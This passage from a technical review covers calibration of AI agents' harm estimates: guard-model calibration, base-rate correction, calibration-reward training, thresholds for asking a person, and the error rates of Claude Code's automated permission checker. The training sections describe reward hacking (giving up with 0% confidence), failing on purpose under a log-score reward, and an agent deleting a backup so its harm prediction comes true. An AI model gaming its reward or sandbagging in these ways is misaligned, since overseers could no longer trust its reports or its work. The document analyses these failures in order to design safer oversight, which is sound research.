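Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of about 6.5. According to the paper's text, it had the lowest ECE of the three methods, but in the paper's table isotonic regression is slightly lower. The difference is meaningless with 128 test plans in 15 groups, and Platt scaling is a sensible choice given that only 60 cases were available.

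Other figures are harder to reconcile. The three data splits contain 300, 63 and 128 plans, for a total of 491, but the benchmark has only 428. At a cutoff of 0.70, the corrected score alone caught 39 of the 103 unsafe test plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each contributes a squared error of at least 0.09, and the Brier score across all 128 test plans must be at least 0.045. The reported Brier score is 0.041, so the two results can't both describe the same scores.

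The improved calibration also didn't help the system catch more unsafe plans. Fixed rules caught 94% of them at every threshold tried. The system mainly used the score to decide whether to block a plan outright or ask the user to confirm it, and the score raised the accuracy of that decision from 37% to 64%.

### Guard models since 2024

Guard models have been studied more, though their labels show whether content breaks a policy, not whether an action did damage. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Most were overconfident, with predictions clustered between 90% and 100%. Even the best-calibrated model had an average expected calibration error of 11.4 percentage points.

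The researchers fitted a temperature for each model on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied that temperature to all the others. For the first Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 20.5 to 9.4 points, but the average over seven sets of user prompts fell only from 28.5 to 26.3. On model responses, ECE improved by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards and worsened by 3.1 points for the ninth, MD-Judge.

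They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled cases. The developer gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and treats the probability it assigns to each label as bias. The developer then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the empty input. This improved calibration for most of the guards on prompts but often worsened it on responses, where Llama Guard 2's ECE rose from 23.2 to 30.2.

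Contextual calibration, which divides the probability of each label by the probability the model gives that label on an empty prompt and then renormalizes, would be a dangerous way to correct harm estimates. Llama Guard 2 gave an empty prompt a 98.9% chance of being safe, so the correction would raise a 10% unsafe rating to about 91%. When harm is rare, a calibrated model should lean strongly toward "safe" in the absence of evidence, and this correction removes that lean.

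Two years later, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) got much better results from temperature scaling by fitting and testing on the same mixture of data. Six general-purpose models judged about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Half of the items were harmful, so it was reasonable to pull the estimates toward 50%. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which would raise a raw harm estimate of 1% to between 15% and 38%. A temperature fitted on a balanced benchmark could therefore make an agent greatly overestimate the risk of routine commands.

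Hu's results also show that a model can have a good ECE and still misclassify many items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and was right only 54% of the time. Scaling with its temperature of 9.0 lowers a confidence of 99% to 62%, much closer to its accuracy, but the model still flags the same harmless items. OLMo-2-7B still missed 54% of the harmful items after scaling.

Guards remain poorly calibrated on agent records. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guards on ATBench, a set of long agent runs, and found ECEs of 22 to 49 points. The worst, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had an ECE of only 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses, so checking it on chat text would not have revealed the problem.

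Pham and colleagues then trained a guard on synthetic data in several formats and compared ways of calibrating it. They averaged the results over ATBench and two benchmarks of policy violations, none of which they used for the fit.

| Method | Average ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 30.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 18.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 15.3 |
| Thermometer, a trained method for setting the temperature | 10.2 |
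| Calibration during training | 7.9 |

The methods hardly changed how well the guard classified the records. They all reduced the error in its scores, but a temperature fitted on synthetic examples left most of it. Pham and colleagues warn that their synthetic runs may be simpler than real ones, so the gap could be larger in deployment.

### When harm is rarer in use than in the test

A correction fitted on a test set is calibrated for that set's share of harmful cases. If 20% of the test cases were harmful but only 1% of the agent's commands are harmful in ordinary use, a 50% estimate that was calibrated on the test set should drop to about 3.9%.

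This follows from the earlier odds formula for a changed base rate. In the test, the starting odds of harm were 1 to 4, and an estimate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. A harmful command is therefore four times as likely as a harmless one to get this estimate. In use, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by four gives 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%.

The correction subtracts 3.2 from the log-odds of every estimate, so it is Platt scaling with A = 1 and B = −3.2. It doesn't change the ranking of the estimates.

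The correction is valid only if the factor of four is the same in use as in the test. Each estimate must go to the same share of harmful commands in use as in the test, and the same must hold for harmless commands. Only the proportions of harmful and harmless commands may change. Statisticians call this label shift, and Cao notes that research has established both the problem and ways to correct it.

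Test sets can easily break this assumption. If the designers chose harmless cases that look dangerous, ordinary harmless commands might get a 50% estimate only a tenth as often as those cases do. The factor would then be 40 instead of four, and the correct estimate would be 29% instead of 3.9%. If instead the harmful test cases were obvious, real harmful commands might get a 50% estimate half as often as those cases do. The factor would then fall to two, and the correct estimate to 2%.

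The new base rate must also be estimated. A developer who finds three harmful commands in a random sample of 300 would estimate 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Over that range, the corrected estimate goes from 0.8% to 11%.

The *NEXUS* score shows how much the correction can matter. About 80% of its test plans were unsafe. If only 1% of plans were unsafe in actual use and the assumption held, a score of 0.75, the blocking threshold, would mean a risk of about 0.7%.

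Developers who add risky actions to a random sample can avoid the assumption if they know the probability with which each action entered the test set. They can then weight each action by the inverse of that probability when they fit the map. A command with a one-in-fifty chance of entering the set counts as fifty commands. The map is then correct for ordinary use, though a few heavily weighted cases can make it noisy.

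### When to refit

Changing the model requires refitting the correction, even if nothing else changes. The temperatures at the two ends of Hu's range turn a raw confidence of 95% into 75% for OLMo-2-7B and 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fitted calibrators can also fail on one new agent while working on most others.

New tools can change the error as well. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents became overconfident when they used web search, which returns noisy results, but their confidence matched their accuracy better when they ran code and saw the output. These results concern the correctness of answers, but an agent that gains a search tool might likewise trust a web page that wrongly calls a command safe, and a map fitted before the change would not account for this.

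The wording of the prompt can also change the direction of the errors. When Hu paraphrased the instructions for four models on three benchmarks, the direction stayed the same in 11 of 12 cases. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four, all with Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. A map that lowers estimates because the agent used to overstate risk would make the errors worse if the agent now understates it. A map fitted to token probabilities would also be too strong for written percentages, which were better calibrated for every model in Hu's test.

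A change in the kind of work is the hardest to notice, because the software stays the same. Dai and colleagues fitted their maps on questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied them to 3,208 questions from a third, Kalshi. Platt scaling worsened the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression worsened it to 0.141. The small model that read the questions lowered it to 0.059.

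If the agent's corrected estimates add up to 12 expected harms and 24 occur, but the estimates still seem to rank actions as well as before, the developer may only need to refit B, which takes fewer harmful cases than refitting both A and B. If the estimates have also become more extreme or less extreme, A needs refitting too.

The new labels should cover both the commands that ran and a sample of the blocked ones, run in a copy of the system. It also helps to store every raw estimate with the model version, prompt, tools and map in use at the time. Otherwise the log will mix numbers corrected in different ways, and nobody will be able to fit a new map to it.

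## Training agents to give better estimates

Recalibration adjusts a number after the agent has written it, so it can't separate two commands that the agent rated alike. Training changes the model, and could improve how well its estimates rank commands by risk as well as how high or low the estimates are overall. The methods below train a model's confidence that an answer is right or that a task will succeed. The same mathematics applies to harm estimates, but training is much harder because harm is rare.

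### A reward for correct answers alone

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the same whether the model states 95% or 40% confidence. Admitting ignorance scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model scores higher on average if it guesses.

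In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that wrote "100%" every time and was right 63% of the time would get the same three scores.

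Training a model to use tools can raise or lower its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, training a small model to use a search tool raised its average confidence on questions it got wrong from 90% to 95%, while training it to run code lowered that average from 92% to 87%.

### Why a Brier reward favors the true probability

Suppose the agent gives a harm estimate q, and the reward is 1 − (q − H)², where H is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

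p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's estimate q affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals the true risk p. If the true risk is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for an estimate of 20%, 0.20 for 0% and 0.25 for 50%. Training the agent doesn't require knowing the true risk, because the recorded outcomes average out to it.

Even a reasonable-looking penalty can produce bad estimates. Training with the absolute difference between q and H as the penalty would teach the agent to answer 0% for nearly every command, because the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 for any risk below 50%.

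### Calibration rewards and ConfTuner

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It adds the Brier term to the ordinary reward:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's confidence that it is right. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally its confidence. Training with the same kind of reward produced the partial transfer from mathematics to factual questions described earlier.

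| On HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The second model, a classifier of the same size, did almost as well, so RLCR's advantage is in large part that the developer has to run only one model. Always forecasting 62.1% would give a Brier score of about 0.235, so the model did learn to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, against 0.46 for the correctness reward and 0.24 for the classifier.

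Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a loss that depends only on the confidence. The model answers a question and then has to write a confidence from 0 to 100. The software reads the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each of these 101 numbers and computes

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ (C − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model puts 60% of its weight on "90" and 40% on "20". The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.50, and training moves weight away from "90". This loss adjusts all 101 weights at once, whereas reinforcement learning would score only the number the model wrote. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the number nearest the true probability.

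That result implies that whole percentages are too coarse for small risks of harm. Perfect training would teach the agent to report every risk below 0.5% as 0%, the nearest whole percentage. A developer could instead let some of the numbers stand for small risks such as 0.01% and 0.1%, since the proof doesn't require evenly spaced values.

The improvement varied widely between models. After training on HotpotQA, the average ECE over five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B.

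### Scoring each step against the end of the run

An agent's individual steps often have no single correct answer, because many routes lead to the same goal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore has Qwen2.5-7B write, with each action, its confidence that the whole task will succeed. When the run ends, the program uses the Brier reward to score the confidence at every step against the final outcome.

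The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the agent attempt each task six times and reinforces the attempts that earned more reward than the group's average. The reward covers calibration, task success and writing the confidence in the right format. Training ran for 120 rounds of four tasks each, or 2,880 attempts, in the household simulation ALFWorld. Hathidara compared four versions of the calibration reward with a control that had none.

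| | Untrained | Control | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Average confidence, all steps | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8.2–16.3% |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC, first three steps, within one task | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
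| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |

Much of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. About 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. Always forecasting the success rate in each test would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with about 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast. This small improvement and the higher AUROC suggest that the agents learned more than the base rate.

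The agent learned which tasks it would fail. Before training, its most likely first-step answer was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its first-step confidence ranked steps with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, up from 0.56. But it did not get better at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed, and none of the four rewards met the criterion Hathidara had set for this before the experiment. An agent with the same limitation in estimating harm would know that cleanups are riskier than code reviews but couldn't tell which cleanup will destroy a dataset.

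Ranking earlier steps above later ones gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 over whole runs, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the trained confidence. Training also didn't help choose which half of the tasks to attempt. In TextWorld, a set of text games, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but Hathidara couldn't separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of writing the confidence more consistently.

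One part of the reward would distort estimates of rare events. Two of the four versions added a bonus of up to 0.1 for estimates near 50%, to stop confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With that bonus, an agent whose chance of success is p earns the highest expected reward by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. For a 5.7% chance of success this is about 18%, close to the average confidence of 16% that both versions ended with. An agent trained to estimate harm this way would learn to report a 1% risk as 15%.

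### Agents that search

*The Confidence Dichotomy* trained three small models to answer questions with a search tool and state a confidence. Its main reward separates right and wrong answers:

- A right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²], which is never less than 1.
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is never more than 0.

Calibration improved most for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQA-verified, a filtered subset of SimpleQA that it had not trained on. Its ECE was 0.192, 68% lower than the 0.610 of the same model trained only to answer correctly. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%, and AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of only 0.583, but the paper used a fixed temperature of 1.5 instead of fitting it. Fitting the temperature might have lowered ECE further, though it couldn't have improved AUROC.

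The plain RLCR reward seemed to do much better, with an ECE of 0.027 and an AUROC of 0.983, but accuracy fell to 21.2%. The paper calls this reward hacking. An agent can get a near-perfect calibration score by giving up on some questions and reporting 0% confidence in its wrong answers.

When the same model solved math problems with a code tool, training with the paper's reward lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.151 to 0.057 on one benchmark, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on much harder competition problems.

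### One reward for acting and estimating

The reward formula determines whether a model can get a higher reward by failing on purpose. Under RLCR, a model that answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, so an honest attempt is better whenever p is above 0. If a log score replaces the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%, so in that range the model does better by failing on purpose, which still gets 0.

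Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
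| Correctness and Brier with double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

By the end of training with a formula that rewarded giving up, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The single-weight Brier reward did not have this effect here, unlike in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. Both results are compatible with the theory, because this reward gives only a very weak incentive to try hard questions. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is only 0.01 higher than for giving up. The separated reward raises this difference to 0.11 if β₁ and β₂ are both 1.

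An agent can also improve its score by influencing the outcome it is predicting. Suppose its reward is 1 − (q − H)², with no penalty for the harm itself. If it estimates risk honestly, it receives 0.76 on average for a command with a 60% risk and 1 for a command that is certain to do harm. It would therefore gain by deleting the backup first to make the harm certain. Subtracting a fixed penalty of at least 1 for harm removes this incentive, because a lower risk then always gives a higher expected reward. This limit matches the result of Tan and colleagues that the Brier term must not weigh more than the reward for being right.

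A developer can also avoid the problem by training a separate instance of the model to estimate harm. If this instance can read files but not change them, it can't make its own predictions come true.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a command has a 1% chance of deleting data the user needs. The table shows how much each answer adds to the expected penalty, compared with answering 1%.

| Answer | Brier | Log score |
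|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, answering 0% instead of 1% worsens the agent's expected Brier score by only 0.0001, which is far too small to matter next to a task reward of 1. The log score is sensitive to relative errors, so it gives the agent a much stronger incentive not to call a small risk negligible.

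Even the log score requires many labelled actions. If the true risk is 1%, a developer needs about 1,100 of them to distinguish a 1% answer from a 0.1% answer, with an average difference in score of twice its standard error. The Brier score requires about 2,000. If the risk and both answers were a tenth as large, either score would require about ten times as many, because nearly all the information comes from the few harmful cases.

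Hathidara's training schedule had 2,880 runs, so if 0.1% of them had done harm, the agent would have seen about three harmful runs. Even with a harm rate of 1%, 94% of the six-attempt groups would contain no harm and would push the estimates toward zero. Rare success caused a similar problem in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent completed 0.9% of its test tasks before training and 1.6% after. Only two or three tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt, too few to measure whether the agent could tell successes from failures.

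Tan and colleagues also designed a reward that combines features of the Brier and log scores. Rewritten for harm, it is

reward = 1 − q + H ln q

Another scoring rule gives the agent 1 − q, plus ln q if harm occurs, where q is its estimate of the risk. If the true risk is p, the expected score is 1 − q + p ln q, which is highest at q = p. For a 1% risk, this rule penalizes an estimate of 0.1% almost as much as the log score does. The expected score for an honest estimate falls steadily as the risk rises, so the agent has no incentive to make harm certain. Like the log score, the rule needs a floor for estimates of 0%.

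In Tan and colleagues' tests, this reward made models lean more toward underconfidence in their answers than other rewards did. The same tendency in estimates of harm would mean overestimating the risk, which is the safer error. But training with this reward was also less reliable. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easy questions was 33% with this reward and 53% with the correctness reward.

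### Labels from simulated harm

A developer can get more harmful cases by running risky commands in disposable copies of a system. If half the training cases are harmful, the Brier reward trains the agent to give estimates that are right for that mix, and the odds formula for a changed base rate converts them to the real rate. With a real base rate of 1%, a trained estimate of 50% becomes 1%, and a trained estimate of 1% becomes about 0.01%. Training on a balanced set therefore moves most estimates into the range where the Brier score and whole percentages work well. As with recalibration, the conversion fails if the simulated cases are easier or harder to judge than real ones.

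Simulation can also give better labels than a single yes or no. The developer could run `rm -rf build/ tmp/ old_runs/` in 100 versions of the folder, find that three lose needed data, and train the estimate toward 3%. This removes most of the chance variation from the label. But someone has to decide how many versions include a backup, and the agent will learn that assumption.

If a language model emulates the tools, the agent learns to predict the emulator's output, which may be wrong. If every dangerous case contains a planted trap, the agent may learn to recognize traps.

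Recorded accidents are another source of labels. Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs, without letting them act. The AUROC of their confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. A formula using only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86, so part of that gain may come from how far along the run was. An accident record shows only what the logged command did, so training on it should keep that command fixed and change only the estimate of harm.

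### Will capable agents correct themselves?

Some researchers doubt that this kind of training will matter for long. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Hua argued that overconfidence in the first very powerful AI systems is a neglected and potentially catastrophic problem. Even if such a system meant no harm, it might build a dangerous technology that it believed was safe. He suggested forecasting as a benchmark, but doubted that there would be enough data to train on it or that good forecasters would also be well calibrated about their own work.

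One commenter replied that any agent capable enough to be that dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and work out how to correct it. General overconfidence shows up in many kinds of task and is easy to correct, since the agent only has to lower its confidence. The commenter argued that an agent that couldn't learn this would also fail at the research needed to do serious damage.

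Another commenter expected agents to notice the problem but not necessarily to fix it without losing other abilities, and said that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. Hua added that an agent might be well calibrated on tasks that are easy to check and overconfident on those that are hard to check.

The experiments support part of each argument. In Barkan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective about contracts after seeing its failures, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Hathidara's agent learned the right average confidence, but not which attempt at a task would succeed. These models are much weaker than the ones the dispute is about, so the experiments can't settle it. The results do suggest that a uniform error in confidence is easier to correct than a poor ranking of which attempts are more likely to succeed.

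The argument for self-correction is also weaker when harm is rare, because the agent may not see its mistakes. Suppose an agent estimates that each command has a 0.01% risk of causing harm when the true risk is 0.1%. After 1,000 commands, there is a 37% chance that none has caused harm, in which case the agent has no reason to change its estimates. Even one harmful command might look like bad luck. More capable agents might find the error without first causing harm, by inspecting files or studying records of other agents' accidents.

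According to another comment in the thread, overconfidence is less of a concern because overconfident agents also fail at their own plans, so people should see failures before an agent can cause the most harm. That may hold for ambitious plans with many steps, but a single deletion command can destroy a dataset without any earlier failure to warn the user.

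## Setting a threshold for acting on the estimate

The hosting software needs a rule for when to run a command and when to ask a person first. Suppose harm would cost *L* and asking costs *c*. Running a command whose probability of harm is *p* loses *pL* on average, while asking loses *c*, provided the person always stops a harmful command. The software should therefore ask when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

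If asking carries a loss of 1 and harm a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. An agent that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 4% runs the command at an expected loss of 2, when asking would have meant a loss of 1.

If the true risk had been 1.8%, the same estimate of 1% would still have led to the right decision, because asking wouldn't have been worthwhile at 1.8% either. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that, in general, an error in the estimate doesn't make the decision worse unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. It therefore recommends working to make estimates more precise only near the thresholds.

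With a threshold of 2%, for example, correcting the earlier agent's estimates of 1%, 10% and 80% to the observed 1.1%, 5% and 30% wouldn't change any decisions.

The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If asking counts as a loss of 1, the threshold is 20% for a loss of 5, 0.1% for a loss of 1,000, and 0.002% for a loss of 50,000. Ruling out harm rates above 0.002% would take about 150,000 harmless trials, so nobody can check estimates that small for most agents. For the worst irreversible actions, it's simpler to ask every time, whatever the estimate.

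If a command could cause several harms, the software should add up their expected losses and compare the total with the time a question takes. In the earlier example of the hour's work and the 200-hour dataset, the total was 0.22 hours, or 0.04 if the agent underestimated the risk to the dataset. If a question takes six minutes (0.1 hours), the software should ask, but with the underestimate it would let the command run.

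### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the cost of asking into a fee for submitting the question, a fee for answering it, and the cost of the delay. In an invented example, the fees total 0.5 and each minute of waiting costs 0.05. If the person answers after ten minutes on average, asking costs 1 and the threshold is 2%. If everyone is asleep and the answer takes eight hours, asking costs 24.5 and the threshold rises to 49%.

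Few users would want an agent to take a 40% risk just because it is night. A deletion can usually wait, so the software should let the agent postpone the command and continue with other work, which avoids most of the harm caused by waiting.

The agent can also look for the answer itself. Another search is worthwhile if the chance that it answers the question, multiplied by the burden of asking someone, exceeds the burden of searching. Listing a folder or checking for a backup takes almost no effort, so an agent should normally do both before it interrupts anyone.

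### Why the software should apply the threshold

An agent may have good estimates and still use a poor threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases. GPT-5-mini handed over about half of its cases when that accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B would have handed over more than half even at 100%.

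These prompts didn't specify how bad an error was compared with asking, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. When the prompt specified that an error was four times as bad as asking, the right threshold was 75%. Including this ratio raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended thinking raised it to 78.8%.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer incurred a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points, and declining to answer scored 0. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty.

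On Humanity's Last Exam, applying the correct threshold externally to the models' stated confidence raised the average score of all ten under high penalties. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.517 to −0.169 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But declining every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten. Their confidence was far too high, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85, and a correct threshold can't compensate for that.

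### How small risks add up

With a 2% threshold, the software never asks about actions with a 1% risk, however many there are. If an agent takes 100 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

It passes 50% at the 69th action, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives for steps that are each 99% reliable.

This doesn't make the threshold wrong, because the 100 actions cause one harm on average, for an expected loss of 50, compared with a loss of 100 from asking about each of them. The expected number of harms is the sum of the individual risks whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the 63% figure assumes independence.

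Some operators can't accept a 63% chance of harm, perhaps because a single leak would end the business. Keeping the risk of a 100-action run below 2% would require a risk of about 0.02% per action, a hundredth of the original threshold. An operator who wants that has probably underestimated the loss by setting it at 50.

Risks also change during a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, where GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the drop. Still, the software should request a new estimate after something goes wrong instead of relying on one from the start.

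A system can also give each run a risk budget, as the one by Pan and colleagues does. If a step's risk score exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step, restores the earlier state and has the agent propose another. Repeated proposals make the system more likely to accept actions whose risk the score underestimates, so the budget may run out later than it should.

### A simulation of different rules

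*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation with no language model to compare several ways of deciding which actions to check. Each action had a probability of failing and a consequence between 0 and 1 if it failed, and the software received noisy versions of both numbers. The actions were 58% read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible.

The software could run an action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person for approval. The researchers assumed, without measuring, that verification leaves 42% of failures, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. A run of 20 actions counted as harmful if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more failed.

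CASEL, the paper's own rule, picks the option with the lowest sum of expected harm, computation and interruption. All the rules below except "no checks" used the same amount of computation.

| Rule | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Check the likeliest failures | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the highest probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
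| CASEL with uncalibrated probabilities | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.5% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget per run | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error of the failure probabilities by 94.5% and their Brier score by 9.3%. But using the raw probabilities instead raised the share of harmful runs by only 1.2 percentage points. Ignoring the consequences raised it by 7.7 points, and ignoring reversibility, by offering verification as the only check, raised it by 8.5 points.

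Zhang and colleagues' design makes calibration look less important than it would be for most operators, because they adjusted the cost weights until every version spent the same amount. This largely cancels any error that makes all the estimates too high or too low. An operator who calculates a threshold as c/L doesn't get this correction. When the researchers halved the probability estimates in a stress test, the share of harmful runs rose to 16.6%, apparently because the software then checked fewer actions.

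The large benefit from weighing consequences also depends on assuming that human approval removes 96% of failures. Only irreversible actions with a high estimated consequence were eligible for approval, so any rule that favored those actions was bound to do well. When every check was half as effective, 21.0% of runs were harmful under CASEL, still fewer than the 24.3% from checking the most likely failures.

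The risk budget made things worse because it ran out late in the run. After that, the software used its checks on low-risk actions because they came last. The budget was also an unreliable limit because the true expected harm of an action exceeded the amount deducted for it in 54% of the steps that ran directly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to guarantee an upper limit on the average loss from actions that run without a check. With 40,000 labelled runs and one action from each, the lowest limit they could certify in every repetition was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true average loss was 0.0035, so an operator would need far more data to certify a limit close to it.

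### Error rates of the check in Claude Code

Claude Code has a mode in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Recent versions start in this mode by default in the terminal and in VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The check allows or blocks each action without giving a probability, so Anthropic's own published measurements of it are error rates, with no calibration figures.

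The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

| Test cases | Number | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that they were harmless | 0.4% blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | An employee refused them, or a later review flagged them | 17% missed |
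| Generated attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Dangerous by design | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Dangerous by design | 11% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant one for accidents, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". With only 52 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

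The check has two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often actions are harmful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each additional harm it lets through, so it is better unless a harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm is a fairly minor problem here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

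The base rate also determines what a flag means. The table applies the 17% and 0.4% error rates to 100,000 actions.

| Base rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Flagged actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

At a base rate of one harmful action in 1,000, about 17% of the actions the check flags are harmful (83 out of 483), compared with about 0.017% of the actions it allows. An operator who knows the base rate can use these percentages as rough harm estimates, but Anthropic hasn't published that rate.

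### People as reviewers

In the August study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89.0%). The check missed only six of the 143 commands that testers refused, so adding these reviewers would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

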